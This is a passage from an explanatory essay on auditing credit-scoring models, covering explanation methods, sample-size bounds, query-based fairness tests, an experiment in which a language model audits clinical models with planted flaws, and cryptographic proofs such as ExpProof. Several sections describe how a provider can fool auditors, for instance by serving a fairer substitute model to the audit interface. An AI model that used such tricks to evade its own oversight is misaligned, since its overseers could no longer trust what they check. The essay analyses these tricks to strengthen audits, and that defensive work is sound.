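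CSET cautions that its findings may not apply to other fields. Its *Key Takeaways from “Putting Explainable AI to the Test”* advises governments to invest in evaluation standards and in people who can judge evaluations. That advice seems sound for credit too, because a regulator could easily mistake a high faithfulness score for evidence that applicants understand their letters.

Existing experiments give reasons for both hope and caution. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 trusted it. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the background, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25.

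That is a large effect in a small group, under favourable conditions, since snow is easy to see and name. Adebayo and colleagues tested a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image models to rely on planted signals and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tested were ineffective, particularly when the signal was something like a slight blur in the background. Some attributions also pointed to a planted signal when the model was not using it. In an earlier study by Adebayo and others, people asked to spot defective models relied mainly on the models' predictions and little on the attributions.

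An auditor usually doesn't know which feature to suspect. If she already suspects postcode, she can test it directly and hardly needs an explanation. She needs one most when she has no suspicion, which is when Adebayo and colleagues found explanations least useful.

People can miss a model's mistakes even when the model is simple and they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments with 3,800 participants in total, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each one. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its good advice more closely. Those who could see a model's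 workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which the researchers suspected was because the extra information overloaded them. Similarly, a loan officer who can see every point on a scorecard may be less likely to notice a large error in it.

Asking people whether they like an explanation is not a good substitute for testing it. In a 2020 study, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found that LIME helped people predict what a model would do with tabular data, but they found no sign that people's ratings of explanations predicted how much those explanations helped.

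Who takes part in a study also matters. Wardatzky and colleagues examined 158 user studies of explanations for recommendations and concluded that the participants often did not represent the people who use such systems. Many studies recruit through crowdsourcing sites, and on one of the largest, workers tend to be younger and better paid than the average for their country. Refused borrowers are likely to differ from these workers in ways that affect how well a letter works, such as having less money and more at stake. A lender that claims its letters are understandable could test them on its own refused applicants. It could ask each applicant which of two changes would have altered the decision, then run both changes through the model to check the answers.

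## What an auditor can establish from queries alone

Many of the checks described so far involve running the lender's model. An outside auditor may have only black-box access, which means she can send applications and see the results but nothing else. What she can establish depends on whether she chooses the applications herself and whether the answers come from the model the lender uses for real customers. A consumer group is in the weakest position if it has only the decisions and letters of the people who contacted it.

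### Explanations as rules with a region

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many such cases an auditor would need. They treat a local explanation as a region around the applicant's file and a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions in that region. The Anchors method produces explanations of exactly this kind. For our applicant, the region might be "income under €30,000 and debts over €15,000", and the rule might be that the lender refuses everyone in it. LIME and gradient methods also fit the framework, but they leave the region implicit. Their linear rule is supposed to hold somewhere near the applicant.

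The auditor receives the file, decision and explanation of each person in a random sample of applicants. The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

$$L(E,f,x)=\Pr_{x'}\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the lender's model, *E* is the explanation method, *R*<sub>x</sub> and *g*<sub>x</sub> are the region and the rule for applicant *x*, and *x′* is a randomly chosen applicant. If 20 people in the sample fall inside our applicant's region and the lender accepted 3 of them, the estimated local loss is 15 percent.

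The auditor also sets a threshold, γ, at which she considers an explanation bad. The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanations reach it:

$$L_\gamma(E,f)=\Pr_{x}\bigl[L(E,f,x)\ge\gamma\bigr]$$

With γ at 10 percent, our applicant's explanation is bad. A lender that gives bad explanations to three applicants in ten has an explainability loss of 0.3. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this measure to a simple average because a lender whose explanations are all slightly wrong could have the same average as one that gives a few people completely false explanations.

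A provider could reduce the loss to zero by drawing each region so tightly that it contains only the applicant, but the explanation would then give no information beyond the decision. The framework therefore also measures locality, λ, the smallest share of applicants inside any explanation's region. If λ is 0.05, every region covers at least one applicant in twenty.

### How many cases the auditor needs

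Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor can estimate the explainability loss from a number of cases of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^{2}}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^{2}\,\varepsilon_1^{2}}$$

The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors the auditor is willing to accept. If ε₁, ε₂ and γ are all 0.1, her estimate of the share of bad explanations may be off by 10 percentage points, and an explanation with a local loss between 9 and 11 percent may count as either good or bad.

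In the procedure behind this bound, the auditor splits her sample in two and uses the second part to check the explanations in the first. The first term is the number of explanations she has to check. It works like the sample size of an opinion poll, and here it is 1/0.1², or 100. The second term is the number of cases she needs to check them. To measure a local loss to within one percentage point (γ times ε₁), she needs about 1/0.01², or 10,000, people in the region. Only a share λ of random applicants will fall there, so she has to collect 10,000/λ cases, or about 200,000 when λ is 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

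Regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres that are very close together, and the model accepts everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. Suppose the explanation for someone on the outer sphere is a linear rule that applies inside a ball. If the ball is large, the curvature of the spheres makes the rule wrong for at least a sixth of the people in it. The rule can do better only if the ball contains no more than 3<sup>1−d</sup> of the population, where *d* is the number of inputs. For ten inputs the limit is 3<sup>−9</sup>, or one person in 19,683, and the auditor needs about 200 million cases. For the lender's forty inputs, the ball would almost certainly contain nobody else on Earth.

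The spheres are deliberately hard to describe, and real loan applications may be much easier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tabular data with few inputs, but they expect the problem to be worst for data such as images.

They also prove a lower bound, which holds for any auditor, however clever. For almost any population, there is some model and some set of explanations for which an auditor with no more than

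$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\max(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)\;\lambda^{\,1-c_1\max(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)}}$$

cases gets the wrong answer at least a third of the time (*c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants). When the tolerances are small, the exponent is close to 1, so the number grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, as it does in the upper bound. The reason is that an auditor who sees hardly anyone inside a region cannot tell whether its rule is accurate. She might hope to make up for this by pooling rough estimates from thousands of regions. The proof closes off that route with a family of models for which fewer than about 1/ε observations in a region reveal nothing about which of the models the lender has.

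The lower bound applies only when both tolerances are under 1/48 and λ is less than ε₂², so it does not show that the 200,000 or the 200 million cases are necessary. With tolerances of 0.01 and λ at 3<sup>−9</sup>, where it does apply, the proof guarantees failure only for samples of a few hundred cases at most, while the upper bound, with γ still at 0.1, is about 20 billion. The theory establishes how fast the required number of cases grows as regions shrink, but not the number itself. Worst-case guarantees can also far exceed what is needed in practice. For one method of computing explanations, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) derives a guaranteed sample size of about 10<sup>11</sup> on census income data, where about 1,000 samples were enough.

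Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users are never in a position to audit explanations. That seems right for estimating the explainability loss, since few consumer groups could collect even 200,000 letters. Catching a lender in one false statement takes much less data. If the lender claims that a rule has no exceptions, a single accepted applicant inside the rule's region disproves the claim, although the group may wait a long time for such a person if the region is tiny.

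One weakness of λ is that it depends on the smallest region, so one unusual applicant can make the whole audit look hopeless. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in an analysis that covers Anchors-type explanations. Its bounds depend, roughly, on the largest number of applicants one could pick so that none falls inside another's region. That number stays small when most regions are broad and overlap, even if a few are tiny. It becomes very large when there are many inputs and the regions are small and separate, so the paper supports the pessimistic conclusion in that case. The paper also shows that the task can be hard even for someone who already knows every decision the model would make, because the loss depends on how many real applicants fall in each part of a region.

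### What a sample of decisions cannot settle

SHAP does not fit this framework because its Shapley values come with neither a region nor a rule. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) take an approach that does cover SHAP. They start with all the models the provider might be using and discard those that would have given this applicant a different estimate. Then they discard those that would have given her a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step rules out some pattern of predictions for other people.

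If decision trees can have any depth, an applicant's SHAP report with independent filling is compatible with any set of predictions for a finite number of other applicants. Some tree makes all those predictions and still gives this applicant the reported Shapley values. A consumer group that knew nothing more about the model could therefore never strictly prove the report false from other people's results. A large random sample could still make it implausible, for instance if the Shapley values did not add up to the gap between the applicant's estimate and the average.

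Günther and colleagues find much the same for gradients on smooth functions, and for Anchors unless the rule holds without exception. The result is the same for any finite number of explanations. But the explanations become informative once the possible models are simple enough, such as trees of limited depth. A lender could make its SHAP reports more useful as evidence by committing to such a limit, which somebody would then have to verify.

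Even a rule that predicts every decision in its region can be wrong about the reason for them. In the earlier two-flag example, the model refused people because of their postcode and ignored income, but everyone with a low income lived in a flagged postcode. The rule "the lender refuses people with low incomes" would have a local loss of zero on that data. No real applicant has a low income and an unflagged postcode, so a bigger random sample would not expose the mistake, and the auditor would have to invent such an applicant.

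### Choosing the queries

An auditor who can submit her own applications also avoids most of the difficulty with small regions, because she can write applications that fall inside them. By the same rough arithmetic, she would need 10,000 queries for each explanation, or a million for 100 explanations, however small λ is. But she would have to know a lot about the lender's customers, because local loss is measured on real applicants and her invented applications would have to resemble theirs.

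The auditor in the work of Yadav and colleagues chooses her queries, and she asks a narrower question: does the model respond to postcode at all? Without any explanations, she can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and look for a pair with different decisions. Suppose she wants a 95 percent chance of noticing if at least 1 percent of all such pairs get different decisions. The number of pairs she needs is

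$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}=\frac{1}{0.01}\ln\frac{1}{0.05}\approx 300$$

where ε is the share of pairs she wants to be able to notice and δ is the chance she accepts of missing it. This works for any kind of model, but a share of one in a thousand would take 3,000 pairs.

With a linear model, a single query is enough if the lender gives counterfactual explanations, as in the earlier example. Other explanations help less. An honest lender could return Anchors regions that contain only applications whose outcome the auditor could have worked out anyway. In the worst case, then, she needs as many queries as she would to learn the model's weights from decisions alone, which is roughly proportional to the number of the model's inputs. In experiments on standard datasets, typical Anchors explanations significantly reduced the number of queries. For a single decision tree, the natural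 explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision, and in the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree.

These savings depend on the lender answering truthfully and the auditor knowing what kind of model the lender uses. If the auditor wrongly believes the model is linear, a counterfactual that leaves the postcode unchanged may convince her that postcode never matters, even though it does for other applicants.

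Yadav and colleagues also describe a general strategy in which the auditor keeps a list of all the models that fit the answers so far, asks whatever question will eliminate the most of them, and stops when the remaining models agree on the property she cares about. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies a similar idea to the fairness of language models without using explanations. The auditor tracks which substitute models reproduce the scores she has already seen, to within a tolerance, and the range of possible fairness values narrows as she asks more questions.

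### Testing decisions without explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can query a lender's model should ignore the lender's explanations. She needs to query the model even to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it, and with the same access she can test for discrimination directly. She designs those tests herself, whereas the lender has no interest in choosing explanations that would reveal discrimination. Some of her tests may closely resemble an explanation method, but what matters to Bordt and colleagues is who designs and runs them.

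Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that a single explanation from a remote service cannot show that the stated reasons are the true ones. The title refers to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but gives them another reason. Associations that suspect this send several people who differ only in skin colour and compare who gets in, rather than questioning the bouncer.

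The same test works on the lender's model, and it is easier to run because two applications can be identical except for the postcode. If the auditor changes the postcode in 1,000 random applications and no decision changes, she can say with 95 percent confidence that such a change would alter fewer than about 0.3 percent of decisions. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, that could still be up to about 300 decisions annually.

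Matched pairs would still miss substitutes for postcode. Bordt and colleagues' own example is a comparison between groups. The auditor assembles her own dataset, runs the model on it and compares acceptance or error rates for men and women or for different areas. This can detect the effect of a substitute, but it does not identify the cause, and part of a gap between two areas may come from differences in income. An auditor who suspects discrimination would do well to run both tests.

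The argument that explanations are redundant is convincing for discrimination but less so for the letter to our applicant, because if the law requires accurate reasons, the auditor has to examine the explanation itself. She can do this with queries too. If the letter states that €6,000 more income would have changed the decision, she can confirm or refute that with one query. She needs many more to find out whether a smaller change would also have worked. Bordt and colleagues leave open exactly which legally relevant properties an auditor can assess by querying a model.

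### When the audit interface differs from the live system

Everything so far assumes that the model answering the auditor is the one that decides about customers. A lender that knows about the audit could connect her to a fairer model and keep using the old one for customers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that more queries would not help her. If the substitute passes the fairness test and its answers are consistent with each other, she cannot tell from those answers whether it is a substitute or a fair model that the lender really uses.

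One proposal is to compare the audit interface with a second source that the provider has not adjusted for the auditor, such as the website that ordinary customers use. For a lender, the decision letters that applicants already have could serve as the second source. The auditor would resubmit those applications through the audit interface, and the lender would have to explain every decision that came out differently, perhaps by showing that it had updated the model since.

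The two sources rarely match perfectly. In a recruitment example, the audit interface has a field for gender but the public website accepts only a CV, so the auditor guesses gender from the first name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use a rule based on the last letter of French names, which is right 94.2 percent of the time. In 127 comparisons with an honest provider, the auditor should therefore expect about seven mismatches from wrong guesses, and only a clearly higher number is suspicious. She must also measure the rule's accuracy from independent data, such as a census, because a provider could understate it to make mismatches caused by manipulation look like guessing errors.

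The researchers tested this in a simulation with the census income data. Their model gave women a favourable prediction at 24 percent of the rate for men, while the audit required at least 80 percent. The simulated provider could appear to meet the requirement by reversing about a third of the unfavourable answers about women. An auditor who used 127 of her 750 queries for comparisons detected this 70 percent of the time. More comparisons would raise the detection rate but make her estimate of fairness less precise. The method fails if the provider recognises the auditor on its public website, which is also a concern for audits with test accounts.

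An auditor without a second source may still know some of the right answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers an auditor who has a private set of cases with known outcomes. A provider that alters its answers to look fair will usually get more of these cases wrong than an honest one would, so an unusually high error rate is a warning sign. The dataset has to stay private because a provider that knows the cases and their outcomes can always choose answers that look both fair and accurate. A public benchmark therefore gives the auditor no protection.

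Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated providers that used four standard methods for making a model fairer, but applied them only to the answers that the auditor saw. The providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. The researchers then gave the auditor up to 5,000 queries in each of four cases. For a model that detected smiles in photographs of celebrities, the provider could no longer hide any unfairness. Providers could still hide some in the other three cases, which were another attribute in the same photographs and two models that predicted employment.

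Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few mistakes and extra ones stand out. Credit scoring is probably closer to the three harder cases. Nobody can predict defaults very accurately, so a dishonest lender could hide its altered answers among many ordinary errors. The auditor would also struggle to build the private dataset, because people whom every lender refused have no repayment record.

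### A blinded test with planted flaws

Query-based audits are hard to evaluate on real systems because nobody knows in advance which flaws those systems have. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, avoided this problem by planting flaws themselves. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on records of 11,749 stroke patients from a large international trial. Each kind was trained once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency at six months, giving eight clean models. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy, giving 24 flawed models.

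The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could run code that sent batches of made-up patients to a model and returned the predictions. It did not see the model's internals or any patient data, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It audited each of the 32 models three times in separate sessions. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging its reports before the first session, and a program applied them.

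| Planted flaw | What it did | Sessions that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted group | Lowered the risk for patients with two or three particular characteristics | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | Made an established danger sign lower the predicted risk, or the reverse | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | Made the risk jump or drop at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay | 24 of 24 |

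The language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 sessions (96 percent). The three sessions on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models. The language model found the flaw in 23 of them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 80 to 99 percent. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

The test conditions were favourable. The planted changes were large. The first kind, for example, would lower a predicted risk of 30 percent to about 14 percent. The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to report, so the test does not show what the language model would find without that hint. Liu and Yang wrote an ordinary program to look for the same three kinds of flaw, using a list of established risk factors, and it found all 24. The interface also returned the audited model's real outputs as exact risk scores, whereas an auditor who sees only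 "accepted" or "refused" learns much less from each query.

False alarms were the main weakness. The language model reported 1,089 problems that the program could check, and 60 percent failed the check, compared with the 10 percent that Liu and Yang had expected. Most of the failures were real features of the audited model that were too small to pass, typically steps in models built from decision trees. But 15 percent of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the audited model. When the language model found a real flaw, it listed that flaw first in all but one session. However, 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models also produced at least one reported problem, so the first item on a list is not reliable. A regulator could use such an auditor to suggest problems, then have a program check each one against the model before anyone confronts the provider.

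Liu and Yang also asked the language model to write a formula that reproduced each model's predictions. The formulas accounted for 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' scores on average, compared with 95.9 percent for a simpler formula that an analyst might fit. They had a median of 128 terms, so they would be useful for calculation but would explain little to a doctor.

The researchers repeated this with white-box access to the two clean neural networks. With the weights available, the formulas accounted for 95.1 percent of the variation, compared with 94.7 percent from queries alone. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the comparison does not show whether access to the weights would help an auditor find one.

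## What deeper access and cryptographic proofs add

Seeing the weights barely improved Liu and Yang's formulas, but an auditor can use deeper access for more than imitating a model's predictions. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a model has no faults. Providers usually object that deeper access would expose trade secrets. Cryptography partly solves this problem, because a lender can now prove some facts about a model without showing it to anyone.

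### From queries to interviews

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. It also gives a good reason to keep querying the model even when more access is available. The model's answers are certainly evidence about the model, whereas a document may describe something the lender planned but never built. This reasoning assumes that the audit interface runs the live model, which the auditor may be unable to confirm.

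Access to the model's parameters can settle some claims that queries cannot. For example, matched pairs can disprove the claim that postcode plays no part, but they cannot prove it. With the model file, software can check every test in the lender's several hundred decision trees. If no test uses postcode, the claim is true of that model for every possible applicant, although the model may still use a substitute for it. Finding a test that uses postcode does not by itself disprove the claim, because that test might never change a decision.

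White-box access also saves work. Casper and colleagues note that many black-box methods for finding a model's weak points use large numbers of queries to estimate its gradients, which anyone with the weights could compute directly.

Some claims are about the development process rather than the finished model. If the lender says it never trained on race, the auditor needs the training data. To check that the lender chose its explanation method before seeing the results, she needs records of earlier runs. Casper and colleagues call access to such material outside-the-box access, and include code, documentation, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. These records can also suggest what to test. If the training data contains only people the lender accepted, for example, she might first test how the model treats applicants unlike them.

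Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add interviews with staff. A data scientist can tell the auditor why the team compared applicants with one reference population rather than another, a reason that may not be recorded in any file. But the answer is still the provider's own statement. If the data scientist says the team ran the explanation software once but the job records show fifty runs, the records are better evidence.

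| Access | Claims it helps to check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | "This change would have reversed the decision"; "postcode plays no part", if it is false | Rare exceptions; whether the live system is the same |
| Parameters | "Postcode plays no part", if it is true | Substitutes; why the lender built the model this way |
| Training data and documents | "We never trained on race"; "we tell people that AI is used" | Whether the records are complete and genuine |
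| Interviews | "We chose this method for its accuracy" | Whether the answers are true |

Few outside auditors get more access than the first row describes. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading private AI system that had gone beyond queries and limited documentation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) still describes the typical investigator with black-box access as an outside regulator called in after an incident. A company that deploys someone else's model has only a little more access, because it has its own logs and settings but not the weights. A lender that buys its credit model from a supplier may therefore be unable to give its auditor the model file. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making AI companies more restrictive about access, although some publish their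 models' weights.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable AI systems. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. A credit model is much smaller and easier to examine, so the technical obstacles should be lower, but the lender still has to agree to the access.

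Concern about leaks is reasonable, though other industries manage the risk. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors write tests using a mock model and the provider runs them on the real one. Auditors can also work on the provider's premises under a confidentiality agreement, much as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Remote access needs careful design because some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights.

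### Why reading the parameters does not give the reasons

In a scorecard, the weight on income has the same meaning for everybody. In a neural network it does not. The network passes an application through layers of units, and in a common design each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose one unit computes

$$h=\max(0,\;\text{postcode flag}+\text{debt flag}-1)$$

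and the network adds 5 points of risk when *h* is 1. For an applicant with high debts, a flagged postcode adds 5 points. For an applicant with low debts, it adds nothing. The weight on postcode is 1 in both cases, so an auditor who reads it has learned that postcode can matter but not whether it mattered to either person.

An auditor with access to the model's internals could run two loan applications through a unit and compare its outputs. This is easy with one unit, but a second unit might cancel the first one's effect, and units in later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so a single number may not correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise. Even after a full trace, the auditor would have to decide what "the reason" means when two inputs act together.

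Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had worked out in detail how networks perform some simple tasks, but that doing this at scale was still an open challenge. They suggest a more limited use of a network's internals. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics. She could train a small classifier to guess from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user had said they were conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence that the chatbot ignores politics than any collection of sample answers.

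An auditor could try the same with race and a lender's neural network. Failure to recover race would be reassuring if a better classifier would also have failed. Recovering it would show only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment can prevent a lender from swapping its model, even if the lender refuses to show it. In a simple version, the lender joins its model file to a long random number, runs the result through a hash function (a procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters) and publishes the string. The commitment is hiding, because nobody can work back from the string to the model, and binding, because the lender cannot feasibly find a different model that gives the same string. If a court later makes the lender reveal the model and the random number, everyone can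 check them against the string to confirm that the model is the original.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender prove claims about its model without revealing the model. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) introduces the idea with a citizen who wants to convince a benefits office that her income qualifies her for a benefit without revealing the figure. The proof has to meet three conditions. An honest person can always convince the checker of a true statement, a dishonest person has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false one, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true.

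The prover first writes the whole calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications, then encodes the list as a polynomial, such as *x*³ + 2*x* + 5 but with perhaps a million terms. If the calculation is correct, the polynomial satisfies a known equation everywhere. The prover commits to the polynomial before learning the random point at which the checker will test the equation. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If there are 10<sup>76</sup> points to choose from, a false calculation has at most a one in 10<sup>70</sup> chance of passing. The prover also mixes random terms into the polynomial, so the few values the checker sees reveal nothing about the secret.

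In practice, software usually derives the random point from a hash of the prover's commitment. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later, so a lender could attach one to a refusal letter.

### ExpProof

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies these tools to LIME explanations. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes commitments to its model's weights and to a secret random number. The model's general design is public, and the LIME settings are either public or also committed in advance.

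An applicant then submits her details with her own random number. The software adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate the altered copies of her application that LIME needs. Neither side can control the sum, so the lender can't try many seeds and keep the explanation it likes best. That protection would disappear if the lender's website chose the applicant's number for her, and few applicants would supply their own.

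The lender runs its model on the application and on 300 altered copies, fits LIME's linear model to the results, and reports the five inputs with the largest coefficients. It also produces a proof that the copies came from the agreed random numbers, that the committed model gave the stated decision and the outputs for all the copies, and that the coefficients are the ones LIME should have found. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

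The last part would be expensive to prove directly. LIME finds its coefficients by lasso regression, which adjusts them over and over until the error stops falling, and the proof would have to cover every adjustment. Checking a finished answer takes much less. The regression minimises *p*, and every lasso problem has a companion function, *d*:

$$p(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\|Xw-y\|^2+\alpha\|w\|_1,\qquad d(v)=-\frac{n}{2}\|v\|^2-v^{\top}y$$

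*X* contains the *n* altered copies, *y* the model's outputs for them, and *w* the coefficients, while α is the penalty on large coefficients. *v* can be any vector that keeps every entry of *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*v* between −α and α. For any such *v*, *d(v)* is a lower bound on *p(w)* for every *w*. If the lender supplies a *w* and a *v* for which *p(w)* and *d(v)* are almost equal, the coefficients must therefore be almost the best possible.

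Suppose there is one copy with one input, *X* = 1, *y* = 3 and α = 1. The lender says that the best coefficient is 2, which gives *p* = ½(2 − 3)² + 2 = 2.5. It also supplies *v* = −1, which gives *d* = −½ + 3 = 2.5. Because *p* and *d* are equal, the checker knows from two short calculations that no coefficient gives a lower *p*. Had the lender claimed a coefficient of 0, *p* would have been 4.5, and no permitted *v* would have made *d* that high.

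Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on the census income data, German Credit and a set of credit card records, using a server with 64 processors. For neural networks and ordinary LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kilobytes long. At 1.5 minutes per proof, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would need about 100 days of processing on one such server.

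The models were tiny, however. The networks had two layers of 16 units, or about 600 parameters for 20 inputs, and the random forests had five or six trees. Proofs for the forests took about two minutes. The example lender's model has several hundred trees, and the proof has to cover the model's output for every altered copy, so these times are a poor guide to how long its proofs would take. The explanations were more faithful with 5,000 copies than with 300, but a proof would then have to cover all 5,000.

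### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof establishes that the lender ran LIME correctly, but not that the resulting explanation is useful. If the applicant is far from the approval line, the model may refuse every altered copy of her application, and a linear model fitted to identical decisions can't show which features affected them. Yadav and colleagues therefore built a variant that first searches in several random directions for a made-up applicant who gets the opposite decision, then explains the model's behaviour near that person. The explanations were at least as faithful as ordinary LIME's, but proofs took nearly five minutes for neural networks and more than eight for random forests. The letter would also describe the model's behaviour near the made-up applicant rather than the real one.

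A commitment stops the lender from changing σ, LIME's distance setting, from one applicant to the next, but the lender may still have chosen the settings to suit itself. For example, it could try twenty values of σ on past applications and commit to the one that produces explanations mentioning postcode least. Having an auditor or regulator set these values would prevent this without extra cryptography.

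A cryptographic proof of a model's decision does not show that the input data was true. If a credit bureau still lists a debt as unpaid years after the applicant repaid it, the lender can correctly prove that its model refused someone with that debt. The applicant would find the mistake only by seeing the inputs, so a plain list of them would be at least as useful to her as the proof.

The commitment also does not show that the model is good or that its explanations are honest. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. They suggest adding a proof of training, which *ZKBoost* (2026) provides for XGBoost, a widely used program for building decision trees. The proof shows that the standard training procedure, run on a committed dataset, produces the committed model. This rules out a model edited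 by hand, but the provider could still have chosen the data selectively. The commitment must also be the same for everyone, since a lender could keep two models by publishing one commitment for applicants and another for the auditor.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that dishonest developers can exploit gaps like these, and that technical verification can then lead to misplaced trust. Refusal letters carry this risk because "cryptographically verified" sounds like a much larger promise than "we ran LIME correctly". Still, ExpProof prevents two of the provider's easiest tricks, swapping the model and rerunning the explanation, and a single applicant can check the proof. The consistency checks studied by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg might need hundreds of thousands of letters, but they test whether the explanation is right about other people, which ExpProof does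 not.

### Letting the provider do most of the work

Many claims are about averages, which an auditor can check without proofs about individual calculations. For example, the lender might say that 90 percent of its refusal letters name a change that would have reversed the decision. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the lender can do most of the testing without the auditor having to trust its results.

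If the auditor accepts the claim when the true figure is within 1 percentage point of 90% and rejects it when the figure is more than 2 points away, the gap between these limits, *g*, is 0.01. Ignoring constants, the lender then has to test about 10,000 letters (1/*g*²) and the auditor about 100 (1/*g*).

In the simplest version, the auditor picks the 10,000 letters. The lender reruns its model with the change stated in each one and reports which decisions flipped. The auditor checks that the reported total is close enough to 90 percent, then repeats a random selection of the tests herself. A lender whose true figure is just under 88 percent would have to misreport roughly 100 of the 10,000 results to pass. If she repeats 100 tests, she has a 63 percent chance of catching at least one false result, and repeating 300 raises the chance to 95 percent. The full protocol needs a similar number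 of tests but exchanges less data.

Rerunning a credit model takes almost no work, so for this claim the auditor might as well do all 10,000 tests. The method is more valuable when each result takes human work. For example, Couteau and colleagues mention measuring how well a population understands text. A lender could interview thousands of applicants about their letters, and the auditor could repeat a few hundred of the interviews. Two interviewers will sometimes judge the same applicant differently, and the protocol allows for this as long as *g* is more than twice their rate of disagreement. If they disagree about 3 percent of applicants, the auditor cannot detect differences smaller than about 6 percentage points.

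The auditor still has to collect all 10,000 cases. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for a real population, help from the provider cannot reduce the order of that number unless the figure being checked is close to 0 or 100 percent. With computer-generated applicants she needs only about 100, and a public lottery draw can select a test set that many auditors reuse, but the result then applies to the generated population. If that population differs from the real one by 1 percent (in total variation distance, the largest possible difference in the probability of any event), a claim about everyone is off by at most 1 percentage point. A claim about a group that makes up 5 percent of the generated applicants could be off by as much as 50 points under the guarantee, which is too loose to be useful for investigating how the lender treats a minority.

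The lender must also keep the same model throughout. Couteau and colleagues assume this and call the link with cryptographic proofs one of the most important next steps. A natural way to make that link would be for the lender to publish a commitment to its model before the auditor chooses her cases, though it would then need to prove that its answers came from that model.

### Publishing a model that people can read

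The cryptography is needed because the lender wants to keep a complicated model secret. The applicant would learn more from a published scorecard than from a LIME explanation with a valid proof.

Rudin's first argument for such models, quoted in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), is that an explanation that matched the original model for every input would be the original model, so the lender could use it directly. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and one that is right 90 percent of the time misinforms a tenth of the people who rely on it. Rudin also rejects the belief that accuracy requires complexity. On structured data with meaningful inputs, which describes most loan applications, complex models and good interpretable ones perform about equally well. One reason, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin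 co-wrote, is that many different models fit the data about equally well when outcomes are noisy, and some are likely to be simple.

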